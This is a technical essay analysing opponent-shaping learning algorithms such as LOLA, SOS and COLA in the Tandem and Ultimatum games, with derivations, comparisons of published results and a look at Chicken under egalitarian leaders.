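The two riders in Tandem face opposite ways on one bicycle and pedal with forces *x* and *y*, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only when one rider pedals forwards about as hard as the other pedals backwards, so that *x* + *y* is near zero. But pedalling forwards is easier, so each rider would like their own number to be high. Letcher and colleagues turned these two wishes into the payoffs

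$$V_1 = 2x - (x+y)^2, \qquad V_2 = 2y - (x+y)^2.$$

Both riders pay the same penalty, which depends only on the total force *s* = *x* + *y*. The average of the two payoffs also depends only on *s*:

$$\frac{V_1 + V_2}{2} = s(1-s) = \frac14 - \left(s - \frac12\right)^2.$$

### What the riders could achieve

Each rider's own gradient is 2 − 2*s*, so both gradients are zero when *s* = 1. Every entry of the matrix *H* is −2, which makes *v*ᵀ*Hv* equal to −2(*v*₁ + *v*₂)². This is never positive, so every point on the line *x* + *y* = 1 is a stable fixed point. Each point is also a Nash equilibrium, because a rider's payoff is a downward-curving parabola in their own force and reaches its maximum where the gradient is zero. At the point (*x*, 1 − *x*), the riders get 2*x* − 1 and 1 − 2*x*, which average 0.

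The average payoff is highest at *s* = 1/2, where it is 1/4. (Hutter writes the total payoff as −2(*s* − 1/2)² + 1/8, but the constant should be 1/2.) From any equilibrium, both riders would gain 1/4 if each eased off by 1/4, so all the equilibria are Pareto-dominated. But the line *s* = 1/2 is not stable, because a rider there who pedals 1/2 harder gains 1/4 and lowers the other's payoff by 3/4.

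An average payoff of 0 with *s* = 1 therefore means the learners found an equilibrium, and a positive average means they did better than any equilibrium. A negative average with *s* above 1 means they pushed too hard.

When both riders use the same rule, we learn little from their individual payoffs. Two naive learners always have the same gradient, so the difference *x* − *y* never changes, and the rider who starts out pedalling harder keeps the lead. The difference also stays fixed for two LOLA learners or two SOS learners. At *s* = 1, player 1's payoff equals this difference. Hutter draws each starting force from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the final payoffs of two SOS learners have a standard deviation of about 1.4 even though every pair ends at an equilibrium.

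### Where LOLA comes to rest

Suppose the riders are at an equilibrium, *x* = *y* = 1/2, and η = 0.1. Player 1's naive term is zero, and its anticipate term is also zero because player 2 has no reason to move. Each unit of *x* lowers player 2's gradient by 2, and each unit of *y* lowers player 1's payoff by 2, so the shape term is 0.1 × (−2) × (−2) = 0.4. Player 1 therefore pedals harder, expecting player 2 to ease off. Player 2 does the same, and they push against each other. Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour arrogant.

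At any other total, a Taylor LOLA learner follows

$$\underbrace{2(1-s)}_{\text{naive}} \;-\; \underbrace{4\eta(1-s)}_{\text{anticipate}} \;+\; \underbrace{4\eta s}_{\text{shape}},$$

which is zero when

$$s = \frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta}.$$

At η = 0.1 the total is 4/3 and the average payoff is −4/9. In 300 runs by Letcher and colleagues, with starting forces near zero and δ = η = 0.1, LOLA also averaged −4/9, while SOS averaged 0.

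Exact LOLA needs a slightly different calculation. A rider who expects the other to take one naive step expects the total to become (1 − 2η)*s* + 2η, and so maximises 2*x* − ((1 − 2η)*s* + 2η)². Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

$$s = \frac{1-2\eta+4\eta^2}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

At η = 0.1 this is 1.31, with an average payoff of −0.41. The original LOLA of Foerster and colleagues, which has no anticipate term, would stop at 1/(1 − 2η), or 1.25, with an average payoff of −0.31. Anticipation lowers the payoff here because beyond *s* = 1 each rider expects the other to brake, and so brakes less.

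A larger look-ahead rate η increases the overshoot. For Taylor LOLA, the resting total grows without limit as η approaches 1/4. Letcher and colleagues state that it exceeds 1 for every positive η, but this holds only below 1/4. Above 1/4, the formula gives a total below 1, but the learners move away from that point instead of settling there. For exact LOLA, the corresponding limit is η = 1/2.

SOS's two tests prevent the overshoot. Just beyond *s* = 1, the LookAhead gradient points back towards the equilibrium and the shape term points away from it. The first test stops shaping from reversing the LookAhead direction. The second keeps *p* at or below 8(1 − *s*)² close to the line, so shaping fades faster than the pull back towards *s* = 1. Letcher and colleagues saw *p* fall this way in their runs. SOS learners that they started at LOLA's resting points moved to better payoffs.

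Their convergence theorem does not cover this result because it requires *H* to be invertible. In Tandem the equilibria form a line, so the determinant of *H* is zero everywhere. A learner nudged along that line is not pulled back to the point it left.

SOS also needs a small enough look-ahead rate, because it takes its direction from the LookAhead gradient. In Tandem, that gradient is 2(1 − 2η)(1 − *s*), which changes sign at η = 1/2 and points away from the equilibria at higher rates. This explains why Willi and colleagues found that SOS, like LOLA, diverged at η = 1.

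### The look-ahead rate depends on the units

An earlier version of Tandem appears in Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, under the name Humility game. Its payoffs are

$$V_1 = 10x - \tfrac12(x+y)^2, \qquad V_2 = 10y - \tfrac12(x+y)^2,$$

and its equilibria lie on *x* + *y* = 10. This is Tandem in other units, with forces ten times as large and payoffs fifty times as large. The change of units also halves the effect of the look-ahead rate: LOLA with η = 0.1 in the Humility game behaves like LOLA with η = 0.05 in Tandem. A look-ahead rate therefore means little unless the payoffs are given with it.

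Two papers report very different scores for LOLA in Tandem, even with the same payoffs. Qiao and colleagues ran it 100 times and got −1.31 for each rider, about three times as bad as the −4/9 that Letcher and colleagues report. Qiao and colleagues mention 0.1 as an example learning rate, but the Taylor formula gives −1.31 at η = 0.15. A modest difference in the look-ahead rate would be enough to explain the gap.

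### Is a wrong model of the other rider to blame?

LOLA falsely assumes that the other rider's next step will respond immediately and that the other rider is naive, and Letcher blamed the overshoot on both assumptions. Later discussion focused on the second, so the obvious remedy seemed to be giving each learner a correct model of the other rider.

Letcher had already tried a partial version in the Humility game. With η = 0.05, two ordinary LOLA learners that started level got about −3 each, compared with 0 at the equilibrium. Second-order LOLA learners, which assume that the other is an ordinary LOLA learner and so might ease off, did slightly better, with −2.4. Their model is still wrong because each faces another second-order learner, and they still assume that the other responds immediately.

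Raising the order further does not necessarily help. Willi and colleagues prove that at η = 1 the sequence of higher-order LOLA rules never settles. Let *h*ₙ be the step that the *n*th-order rule prescribes, with *n* = 0 for naive learning. They show that for both players

$$h_n = 2^{n+2} - 2(1+s).$$

For *n* = 0 this is 2 − 2*s*, the naive step. Now suppose that the formula holds for order *n* − 1. A player who expects the other to take the step *h*ₙ₋₁ expects the total to become 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 − *s*, and so follows the gradient of

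$$2x - \left(2^{n+1} - 2 - s\right)^2,$$

which is 2 + 2(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 − *s*) = *h*ₙ. The formula therefore holds for every order, and its first part doubles each time.

At the equilibrium, the prescribed steps are 0, 4, 12, 28 and so on. They grow because each rider believes that adding one unit of force will make the other rider reduce theirs by two. The harder a rider expects the other to push, the harder that rider pushes to make the other back off.

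The same recursion converges when η is below 3/8, which is consistent with the measurements of Willi and colleagues. They scored each rule by the squared difference between the step it gives and the step that would be right if the other player used the same rule. Between ordinary and sixth-order LOLA, this score fell from 2.61 to 0.66 at η = 0.3, hardly changed at η = 0.5, and rose from 128 to 131,072 at η = 1.

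COLA avoids this regress by searching directly for rules that predict each other. At η = 1, Willi and colleagues found two solutions by hand, in each of which both players use the same rule:

$$f = 1 - \frac{s}{2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad f = -2(s+1).$$

The first rule is easy to check. If player 2 is about to move by 1 − *s*/2, the total will be 1 + *s*/2, and the gradient of 2*x* − (1 + *s*/2)² with respect to *x* is 1 − *s*/2, which is the move player 2 expects from player 1. But neither rule stays at the equilibria. At *s* = 1, the first makes each rider pedal 1/2 harder, and the second makes each pull back by 4. Willi and colleagues also prove that, at any look-ahead rate, no consistent pair of linear rules preserves more than one of Tandem's equilibria.

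A correct model does reduce the damage. For a general η, the consistent linear rule that higher-order LOLA approaches at low rates comes to rest at

$$s = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1+8\eta}}{2},$$

where the average payoff is exactly −2η. At η = 0.1 that is −0.20, about half the loss of exact LOLA.

It is possible to separate Letcher's two mistakes by adding two rules that do not count on an immediate response. One is LookAhead, which still assumes a naive opponent. The other is competitive gradient descent, which Willi and colleagues show to be what LookAhead becomes when each player models the other at ever higher orders. In Tandem, its two players predict each other's steps correctly. At η = 0.1 the four rules come to rest as follows:

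| | Treats the other's next step as fixed | Expects the other's next step to respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumes the other is naive** | LookAhead: *s* = 1, average 0 | Exact LOLA: *s* = 1.31, average −0.41 |
| **Predicts the other's step correctly** | Competitive gradient descent: *s* = 1, average 0 | Consistent linear rule: *s* = 1.17, average −0.20 |

The two rules that treat the step as fixed keep the equilibria, while the two that expect a response lose them. So in Tandem, assuming an immediate response causes the overshoot, and using the wrong model of the other rider makes it larger. This fits Letcher's original account, which included both mistakes, and contradicts the claim that inconsistency alone was responsible.

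Letcher's work also hints at this. In a "soft" form of second-order LOLA, each learner assumes the other is an ordinary LOLA learner but treats the other's next step as fixed. In the Humility game, two such learners ended slightly better off than at the equilibrium, because each modelled the other as pushing too hard and so pushed less itself.

Without the assumption, LOLA learners do not reach cooperation in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Willi and colleagues describe arrogance under consistent shaping as a fundamental open problem.

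Their experiments also show why convergence is a poor measure of success in Tandem. At η = 1, COLA converged while LOLA, eighth-order LOLA and SOS diverged. COLA's learned updates nearly always pointed the same way as LOLA's, which fits the first of the two rules above but not the second. The first rule comes to rest at *s* = 2, where the average payoff is −2, worse than the 0 that both riders would get if neither pedalled.

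### When pushing pays

Hutter also tested riders that used different algorithms, pairing LOLA with SOS in 100 runs with exact gradients and δ = η = 0.1. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but when LOLA was paired with SOS, LOLA did well at the expense of SOS. Hutter concludes that the choice of algorithm is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side does better with LOLA whatever the other side chooses, yet both would do better if both chose SOS than if both chose LOLA. Hutter expects competing developers to choose LOLA unless they have some agreement.

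The formulas above show how LOLA exploits SOS. The SOS rider stops adjusting only at *s* = 1 and the LOLA rider only at *s* = 1.31, so no total stops both. At some total in between, the LOLA rider keeps pedalling harder and the SOS rider keeps easing off by the same amount, so the total stays constant while the difference between the riders grows. If SOS uses *a* = 0.5 and a small *b*, the total settles near 1.19, and every learning step then moves about 0.03 of payoff from the SOS rider to the LOLA rider.

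This pairing therefore has no final score. Running the experiment for twice as long roughly doubles the gap, so the size of LOLA's advantage depends more on when the experimenter stopped than on the algorithms. But the ranking that makes the choice a Prisoner's Dilemma appears within a few dozen steps and does not reverse.

A naive learner would lose even faster, at about 0.05 per step. LOLA's model is correct against that opponent, and pushing hard works as intended.

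Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. M-FOS earned 3.88 per round against a naive learner, which earned 1.08. When M-FOS played its variant M-FOS-H, each earned only about 1.05.

Levi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from the same game. They compared objectives instead of learning rules. Each player picks the greedy, egalitarian or fairness objective and plays the force that would maximise it against a selfish best reply. Their grid search covers forces from −2 to 3. The row player's payoff comes first:

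| | Greedy | Egalitarian or fairness |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| **Egalitarian or fairness** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

Greedy is strictly dominated, meaning a player does worse by choosing it whatever the other player chooses. Levi and colleagues point out that this gives even a selfish player a reason to pursue a non-selfish objective.

The figures follow from the best reply, which is *y* = 1 − *x*. A leader who counts on this reply expects a payoff of 2*x* − 1, which grows without limit as *x* increases. The greedy objective therefore has no best force in the full game, and has one here only because the search stops at 3. Each greedy rider plays 3 and expects a payoff of 5, because it expects the other to play −2. The total force is 6 instead of 1, so each gets 2(3) − 6² = −30. The best choice under both the egalitarian and fairness objectives is *x* = 1/2,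 because the two expected payoffs are equal there.

If the upper limit were *B* instead of 3, and the range still included the reply 1 − *B*, two greedy riders would get 2*B* − 4*B*² each. That is −2 for a limit of 1, −12 for a limit of 2 and −380 for a limit of 10. The figure of −30 therefore depends on the search range, but greedy play is dominated for any limit above 1/2. A player who chooses greedy instead of 1/2 gets (*B* − 1/2)² less against a rider who plays 1/2, and 3(*B* − 1/2)² less against a greedy rider.

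The two papers reach different conclusions because their players have different options. Hutter's SOS rider keeps adjusting to the other rider, so it can be pushed into conceding. In Levi and colleagues' table, neither rider adjusts. The egalitarian rider stays at 1/2 even when the other pedals at 3, so the greedy rider takes a loss without gaining a concession.

Greedy is no longer dominated if we add to the table a third kind of player, one that watches the other's force and gives the best reply. Against this follower, a greedy rider gets 5 and leaves the follower with −5, while an egalitarian rider gets 0. Hutter's comparison is the better guide for choosing between agents that will keep learning after they meet, while the table of Levi and colleagues suits agents whose strategies are fixed beforehand.

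### Giving each rider a stake in the other's payoff

None of these self-interested pairs reaches the joint optimum at *s* = 1/2. The egalitarian riders of Levi and colleagues do not reach it either, because each still expects a selfish reply, and that reply always brings the total back to 1. Qiao and colleagues reach it with preference-based opponent shaping, which replaces each agent's objective with

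$$V_1' = V_1 + c_1 V_2, \qquad V_2' = V_2 + c_2 V_1.$$

The weight *c* is positive for an agent that tries to raise the other's payoff and negative for one that tries to lower it. With both weights at 1, the riders share the objective 2*s* − 2*s*². Its gradient is 2 − 4*s*, so they stop at *s* = 1/2.

Qiao and colleagues first set the weights by hand and then let the agents learn them. The agents update their forces by applying the SOS rule to the new objectives, and they change their weights much more slowly. To update its weight, an agent estimates how changing it would affect its new objective, assuming the other agent's weight will move in proportion to its own. The agent starts with a proportion *K* of 1 and then estimates *K* from recent changes in both weights. Once the forces have nearly settled, the weights keep rising as long as *K* is positive and *c*₁*c*₂ is below 1. In 100 runs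 of Tandem, both weights reached about 1.00, and the riders got 0.24 and 0.26, close to the best possible 1/4 each.

This success requires equal weights. A rider with weight *c* is content only when *s* = 1/(1 + *c*), so two riders with different weights never settle. The rider with the lower weight pedals harder and harder, while the other keeps backing off. Qiao and colleagues prove that two agents share one goal, up to scale, whenever *c*₁*c*₂ = 1, and they call this the maximisation of cooperation. But a shared goal doesn't ensure that the riders in Tandem settle. With weights of 2 and 1/2, the shared goal is *V*₁ + 2*V*₂, which increases without limit as rider 1 backs off and rider 2 speeds up.

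The method showed the same weakness when paired with other algorithms. Against SOS and competitive gradient descent, it ended at an ordinary equilibrium. Against LOLA, it learned a positive weight, and LOLA exploited it. A rider would have no incentive to move from the total where Taylor LOLA settles at η = 0.1 only if its weight were −1/4, meaning it would give up some payoff to reduce the other rider's.

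The method solves Tandem if one designer controls both riders and wants the highest total payoff, though giving both riders the total payoff as their objective from the start would achieve the same result more simply. If Tandem is meant to test whether self-interested learners can avoid pushing too hard, the method replaces it with an easier game, as it did with the Stackelberg Leader Game. Under the original payoffs, a rider can still gain by leaving *s* = 1/2.

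Learning the weights narrows this gap a little, since nobody tells the agents to cooperate. But the update rule assumes that goodwill will be returned. This holds in self-play, because the other agent runs the same rule, and fails against LOLA, whose weight on the other rider's payoff is fixed at zero.

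## The Ultimatum Game: testing how a gain is divided

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each takes the suggested share; otherwise, neither gets anything. Unlike in Tandem, where both riders lose if both push too hard, one player's gain comes directly out of the other's share, and both lose only if they fail to agree.

### How people play it

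Werner Güth began planning the first Ultimatum Game experiment in 1977, with a grant of 1,000 German marks, as Güth and Kocher (2013) recount in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. Participants in earlier bargaining studies usually met face to face, so looks, trust or prior acquaintance could affect the result. Güth wanted the simplest form of bargaining with as few of these influences as possible.

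If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, because refusing brings nothing. A proposer who knows this should offer the smallest positive amount possible. Economists call this reasoning, from the last move back to the first, backward induction.

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 proposers divide sums of 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven of them offered an equal split, and the average offer was 37 per cent. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32 per cent, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

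Later experiments confirmed the pattern. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum on average, and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. Average offers in single studies ranged from 26 per cent in Peru to 51 per cent in Japan, though these two studies had only 21 and 11 participants. Proposers offered a smaller share of larger sums, but the difference between the smallest and largest sums was less than 6 percentage points.

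Most refusals are of low offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, reports that most recipients refuse offers of 20 per cent or less. People's idea of a fair share also depends on how they got their roles. Güth and Kocher report that when Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles, with proposers paying about twice as much as responders, responders' shares were about a third and equal splits almost disappeared.

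### The version for learning agents

Hutter reduced the proposer's choice to two offers. The proposer has ten dollars and offers either a fair split of 5–5 or an unfair split of 8–2. The responder always accepts the fair split, so its only decision is what to do about the unfair one:

| | Accept an unfair offer | Refuse an unfair offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair offer** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Unfair offer** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

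Let *p* be the chance of a fair offer and *q* the chance that the responder accepts an unfair one. The expected payoffs are

$$V_1 = 5p + 8(1-p)q, \qquad V_2 = 5p + 2(1-p)q.$$

Their sum and difference measure two separate things:

$$V_1 + V_2 = 10\,[\,p + (1-p)q\,], \qquad V_1 - V_2 = 6(1-p)q.$$

The sum of the two players' average payoffs is ten times the fraction of games that end in a deal. Both deals total 10, so the sum is the same whether the deals are fair or unfair. The difference between the average payoffs is six times the fraction of games that end in an unfair deal. It is zero if the players never agree, so a small difference doesn't prove that they split the money fairly. With both the sum and the difference, a reader can work out how often each outcome occurred.

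Backward induction leads to *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, where the proposer makes the unfair offer and the responder accepts it. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is every pair with *p* = 1 and *q* ≤ 5/8. In those pairs, the proposer would get 8*q* on average from an unfair offer, which is no more than the 5 from a fair offer. The responder has no reason to change *q*, because the unfair offer never comes. But these fair equilibria depend on a threat to refuse the unfair offer, and the responder would lose 2 by carrying it out.

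Human proposers may face a similar threat. If most people refuse 20 per cent, most would refuse the 8–2 split, so even a selfish proposer would do better by offering 5–5. This comparison is only suggestive, because the figures come from games with many possible offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies that allowed only two offers.

A leader assumes the other player will make a best reply, and its best strategy depends on its role. As proposer, it makes the unfair offer and expects a payoff of 8. As responder, it keeps *q* below 5/8 and expects 5. If both players lead, the proposer makes the unfair offer and the responder often refuses it. Their expected payoffs are then 8*q* and 2*q*, so both get nothing if *q* is zero.

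### Why simple learners end at the unfair split

The learners adjust the log-odds of *p* and *q*. Hutter gives their naive gradients, which are

$$(5-8q)\,p(1-p) \quad\text{for the proposer}, \qquad 2(1-p)\,q(1-q) \quad\text{for the responder}.$$

The responder's gradient is always positive, so a naive responder always moves towards accepting. The proposer moves towards fair offers when *q* is below 5/8 and towards unfair offers when *q* is above it.

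With log-odds and small steps, the responder always crosses 5/8 before the proposer can reach *p* = 1, so the pair never settles at a fair equilibrium. Both gradients contain the factor 1 − *p*, so the two players slow down together as fair offers become nearly certain, and the responder keeps moving upwards until it crosses 5/8. From *p* = *q* = 1/2, the chance of a fair offer rises only to about 0.57 before it starts to fall.

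But if *q* starts at 0.1 instead, the pair comes so close to *p* = 1 that, with δ = 0.1, the responder needs more than a billion steps to reach 5/8. Any real experiment would stop long before that and record a fair outcome.

The result changes if the learners adjust the probabilities directly instead of their log-odds. The proposer can then reach *p* = 1 in a finite number of steps, where the responder's gradient is zero and both stop. With small steps, this happens when *q* starts below 5/8 and *p* starts above 2*q* − 1/4, which covers 37.5 per cent of all starting points. With log-odds, it never happens. A report of fair splits between naive learners therefore means little unless it also states which parameters the learners adjust and how long the runs were.

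### When a responder learns to refuse

A responder can gain from refusing if the proposer learns from it. This is the influence that LOLA tries to use. For Taylor LOLA with all three terms, the responder's gradient is

$$2q(1-q)(1-p)\,\Big[\,1 - \eta\,(25-16q)\,p^2(1-p)\Big].$$

The 1 in the bracket is the naive term, which favours accepting. The rest of the bracket combines the anticipate and shape terms. The shape term is larger, because a lower *q* makes fair offers more attractive to the proposer and a fair offer gives the responder 5 − 2*q* more than an unfair one.

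The responder moves towards refusing only when

$$\eta\,(25-16q)\,p^2(1-p) > 1.$$

The factor *p*²(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/27, and 25 − 16*q* is at most 25, so the condition cannot hold for any η below 27/100. η must exceed about 0.40 at *q* = 1/2, and 0.75 for a responder that already accepts nearly every unfair offer. The minimums are similar for exact LOLA, at about 0.30, and for Foerster and colleagues' original rule, which has no anticipate term, at about 0.34.

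Even a high look-ahead rate does not guarantee resistance. At η = 1 and *q* = 1/2, the responder moves towards refusing only while *p* is between about 0.29 and 0.93. When fair offers are rare, a small change in the proposer's log-odds hardly changes *p*, so the responder gains little by influencing the proposer. When fair offers are nearly certain, the effect of shaping shrinks faster than the naive term, and the responder moves back towards accepting.

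LOLA also makes the proposer tougher. Its gradient becomes

$$p(1-p)\,\Big[\,5 - 8q - 32\,\eta\,(1-p)\,q^2(1-q)^2\Big].$$

The extra term always favours the unfair offer. Half of it comes from expecting the responder to accept more often, and half comes from unfair offers giving the responder more reason to learn to accept. At *p* = *q* = 1/2 and η = 1, the term exactly cancels the proposer's naive pull towards fairness, while the responder moves towards refusing. LOLA therefore lets each player push for a better share, and the outcome depends on where they start.

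Hutter plotted the gradients for exact LOLA at η = 1 and found regions where the responder moves towards refusing. The plot for SOS had no such regions and looked much like the one for naive learners. A LookAhead responder always moves towards accepting, because the naive gradient it uses is positive whatever the proposer's next step is. SOS does not let shaping reverse the LookAhead direction, so an SOS responder, which has only one parameter, can never move towards refusing.

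This argument depends on Hutter's version of SOS. In the version of Letcher and colleagues, the players share one limit on shaping, so the test applies to their combined gradient. With *p* = 2/3, *q* = 0.1 and η = 1 in the Taylor form, the responder's LookAhead gradient is +0.02 and its shape term is −0.17. But the proposer's LookAhead gradient is +0.92, large enough for the pair to pass the test with shaping at full strength. The responder then moves towards refusing, so an SOS responder can resist under this version.

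### What the experiments found

Willi and colleagues compared COLA, whose two update rules predict each other correctly, with LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent. At a low look-ahead rate, every method ended at the unfair split. At a high rate, only COLA reached the fair split consistently. The learning curves in their appendix use rates of 0.2 and 5.0, with 10 runs for each method. The low rate is below the minimum at which a LOLA responder resists, so LOLA's failure there follows from the formula.

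COLA's success at the high rate is harder to explain. Fourth-order LOLA, which nests the players' models of each other, did not reach the fair split consistently either. Its predictions become more accurate with each order at low rates but less accurate at high ones, so it is not a good test of whether correct prediction explains COLA's success. At a rate of 1.1, COLA's updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as LOLA's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical directions).

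Willi and colleagues consider the fair split the better learning outcome. Under it, the responder gains 3 and the proposer loses 3, so the total is the same. A developer who controlled only the proposer would have no reason to prefer a method that reliably leads to 5–5.

Qiao and colleagues tested their preference-based method here too, first with hand-set weights on the other player's payoff and then with learned ones. The table gives average payoffs over 100 runs, with the frequency of each outcome worked out from the sum and difference:

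| Method | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff | Fair deal | Unfair deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | 5.00 | 5.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned weights | 5.66 | 4.33 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| LOLA | 6.98 | 2.89 | 31% | 68% | 1% |
| SOS | 7.01 | 2.81 | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| Competitive gradient descent | 7.40 | 2.48 | 17% | 82% | 1% |

Their example learning rate of 0.1 is too low for a LOLA responder to resist. If LOLA and SOS used a similar rate, their fair deals may not have come from shaping. Runs that started with a low *q* could have stalled near the fair split, as naive learners do.

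The perfect result in the first row follows directly from the weights. Qiao and colleagues gave the proposer a weight of +1 and the responder a weight of −1, so their objectives were

$$V_1 + V_2 = 10\,[\,p+(1-p)q\,], \qquad V_2 - V_1 = -6(1-p)q.$$

The responder now gains from refusing every unfair offer, because it would give up 2 to deprive the proposer of 8. The proposer prefers either deal to no deal, and only the fair offer is sure to be accepted, so any reasonable learner would reach 5–5 with these objectives. The experiment confirms that hostility can make a threat credible, but it depended on someone knowing which player to make hostile.

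The learned weights were about 1.49 for the proposer and 1.40 for the responder, so neither agent was hostile. A responder with a positive weight has even more reason to accept an unfair offer than a selfish responder does. The fair deals in the second row must therefore have come mainly from the proposer's positive weight.

### Playing more than once

A responder who will meet the same proposer again can refuse now in the hope of a better offer later. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies this with a two-choice version of the game. In each round, the proposer offers half or a small share *l*, and the responder simultaneously demands half or *l*. They fail to agree only when the proposer offers *l* and the responder demands half. Another round follows with probability γ.

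Each player follows a simple rule, such as always choosing high, always choosing low, or starting high and then copying the other player's last choice. Mandal and colleagues asked which fair pairs of rules could survive the arrival of a few players who always choose low. Rules with higher payoffs become more common in the population, and no player values fairness for its own sake.

Two copiers who meet choose high in every round and split equally. But when a copying responder meets an unfair proposer, it refuses the first low offer and then lowers its own demand. The proposer loses one round and gets 1 − *l* in every later one, for an average of γ(1 − *l*). Copying proposers average 1/2, so they hold out only when

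$$\gamma < \frac{1/2}{1-l}.$$

For an 8–2 split, *l* is 0.2 and the limit is 5/8, the same as in the single-round game, because in both an unfair proposer does better once responders accept more than 5/8 of the time. Longer games favour the unfair proposer because copying a low offer means giving in to it, whereas copying a defection in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma punishes it.

A responder who always demands half does not have this weakness. When paired with a copying proposer, it resisted players who always choose low, whatever the value of γ. But Mandal and colleagues found no fair pair that could withstand every kind of unfair newcomer they tried. In simulations with random mutations, where payoffs strongly affected which rules spread, fairness was lower at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.3.

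Studies of Q-learners suggest the opposite. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in the long run. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that these agents generally became fairer when they gave more weight to past experience and future rewards, without any outside incentive. *Decoding fairness* (2024) also uses Q-learners to ask whether fair behaviour can arise from within the individual. Q-learners revise their behaviour as they play, while the players in Mandal and colleagues' model keep one rule for the whole game. The effect of a longer future seems to depend on how the players adapt, so a fair result in one repeated version does not show that repetition promotes fairness in general.

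### Fairness or bargaining power?

Neither *V*₁ nor *V*₂ rewards equality. When LOLA or COLA learners reach 5–5, it is because the responder has bargaining power: it has refused the unfair offer often enough, or seemed likely enough to refuse it, to make that offer unprofitable. If the choice were between 5–5 and 2–8, a selfish proposer would also learn to offer 5–5, but only because 5 is more than 2.

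People's motives are harder to infer. In a single anonymous round, a responder who refuses money gains nothing by it later, and Güth and Kocher argue that mistakes cannot explain how often people refuse substantial but unfair offers. So responders seem to care about more than their own payoff. Proposers could be fair-minded or afraid of refusal, and Oosterbeek and colleagues note that the usual explanation of their offers combines both motives.

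Researchers can give an agent an explicit dislike of inequality. A standard way, which comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, is to subtract a penalty for being behind and another for being ahead:

$$U_i = V_i - d\,\max(V_j - V_i,\,0) - g\,\max(V_i - V_j,\,0).$$

Here *d* is the dislike of being behind and *g* is the dislike of being ahead. A responder who accepts 8–2 gets 2 − 6*d*, which is negative when *d* is above 1/3. Even a naive responder then learns to refuse, and a selfish proposer learns to make fair offers. A proposer whose unfair offer is accepted gets 8 − 6*g*, which is less than 5 when *g* is above 1/2. That proposer prefers the fair split even if the responder would accept anything.

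A player who dislikes being behind can therefore change a selfish partner's behaviour through punishment. Dislike of being ahead needs no punishment, but it helps only if the player with the advantage has it.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) found a similar contrast in larger groups. Even a few agents that disliked earning less than others could bring about cooperation by punishing defectors. Agents that disliked earning more than others could do so without punishment, but only if there were enough of them. In one game, groups of five such agents reached a stable arrangement in which two consistently cleaned up waste for everyone. Delaying the penalty for inequity removed the benefit.

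*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gave Q-learners a fairness objective alongside their own payoff. As the pressure towards fairness increased, the responder's strategy did not always move in the same direction.

To find out why a trained pair reached 5–5, an experimenter can fix one player's behaviour and let the other keep learning. If the proposer always makes the unfair offer, *p* is zero and the shape term disappears. A LOLA responder then learns to accept, whatever its look-ahead rate, while a responder with *d* above 1/3 keeps refusing. If the responder always accepts, a selfish proposer switches to the unfair offer, while one with *g* above 1/2 keeps making the fair offer.

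The second test cannot distinguish a proposer that dislikes inequality from one that values the responder's money more than its own, as the learned weights of Qiao and colleagues illustrate. A proposer with a weight of 1.49 on the responder's payoff would also keep making the fair offer, since it values 5–5 at 12.45 and 8–2 at 10.98. But it would do best by giving away all ten dollars, and it offers an equal split only because the game has no more generous option. If a 2–8 offer were added, this proposer would switch to it, while one that dislikes inequality would keep offering 5–5.

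## The Eagle Game: testing which idea of a good outcome an agent pursues

The egalitarian and fairness objectives both depend on the other player's payoff, but in the Eagle Game only the egalitarian one leads to a good result. Levi and colleagues arrive at this game through two older ones, Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky. In all three games, each player acts as the leader and expects the other to reply with the move that maximizes its own payoff.

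### Chicken: where selfish leaders crash

These are the payoffs for Chicken:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

In each pure equilibrium, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. A selfish leader goes straight and expects a payoff of 1, so two selfish leaders crash. The same problem arises in markets with two firms. Puu (2018) writes in *Stackelberg* that if both firms try to lead, the result is economic warfare, which the firm with better financial backing presumably wins.

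Suppose an egalitarian leader, who wants to raise the lower of the two payoffs, swerves with probability *x*. If *x* is below 0.99, the other driver's best reply is to swerve. The leader then gets 1 − *x* and the other driver gets −(1 − *x*), so the lower payoff improves as *x* rises. Above 0.99, the other driver goes straight, and the lower payoff falls to between −1.99 and −1. The egalitarian leader therefore swerves 99 per cent of the time. Two such leaders are at the mixed equilibrium, where they crash on average once in 10,000 games and get an average payoff of −0.01 each.

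This is far better than −100, but each would get 0 if both always swerved. Neither leader considers that outcome possible, because each expects a selfish driver to go straight against someone who always swerves.

Levi and colleagues also use Baby Chicken, where the payoff for a crash is −3 instead of −100. Egalitarian leaders swerve only two-thirds of the time, crash in one game out of nine and average −1/3. The milder crash makes them worse off because they have to go straight more often to deter the other driver from going straight.

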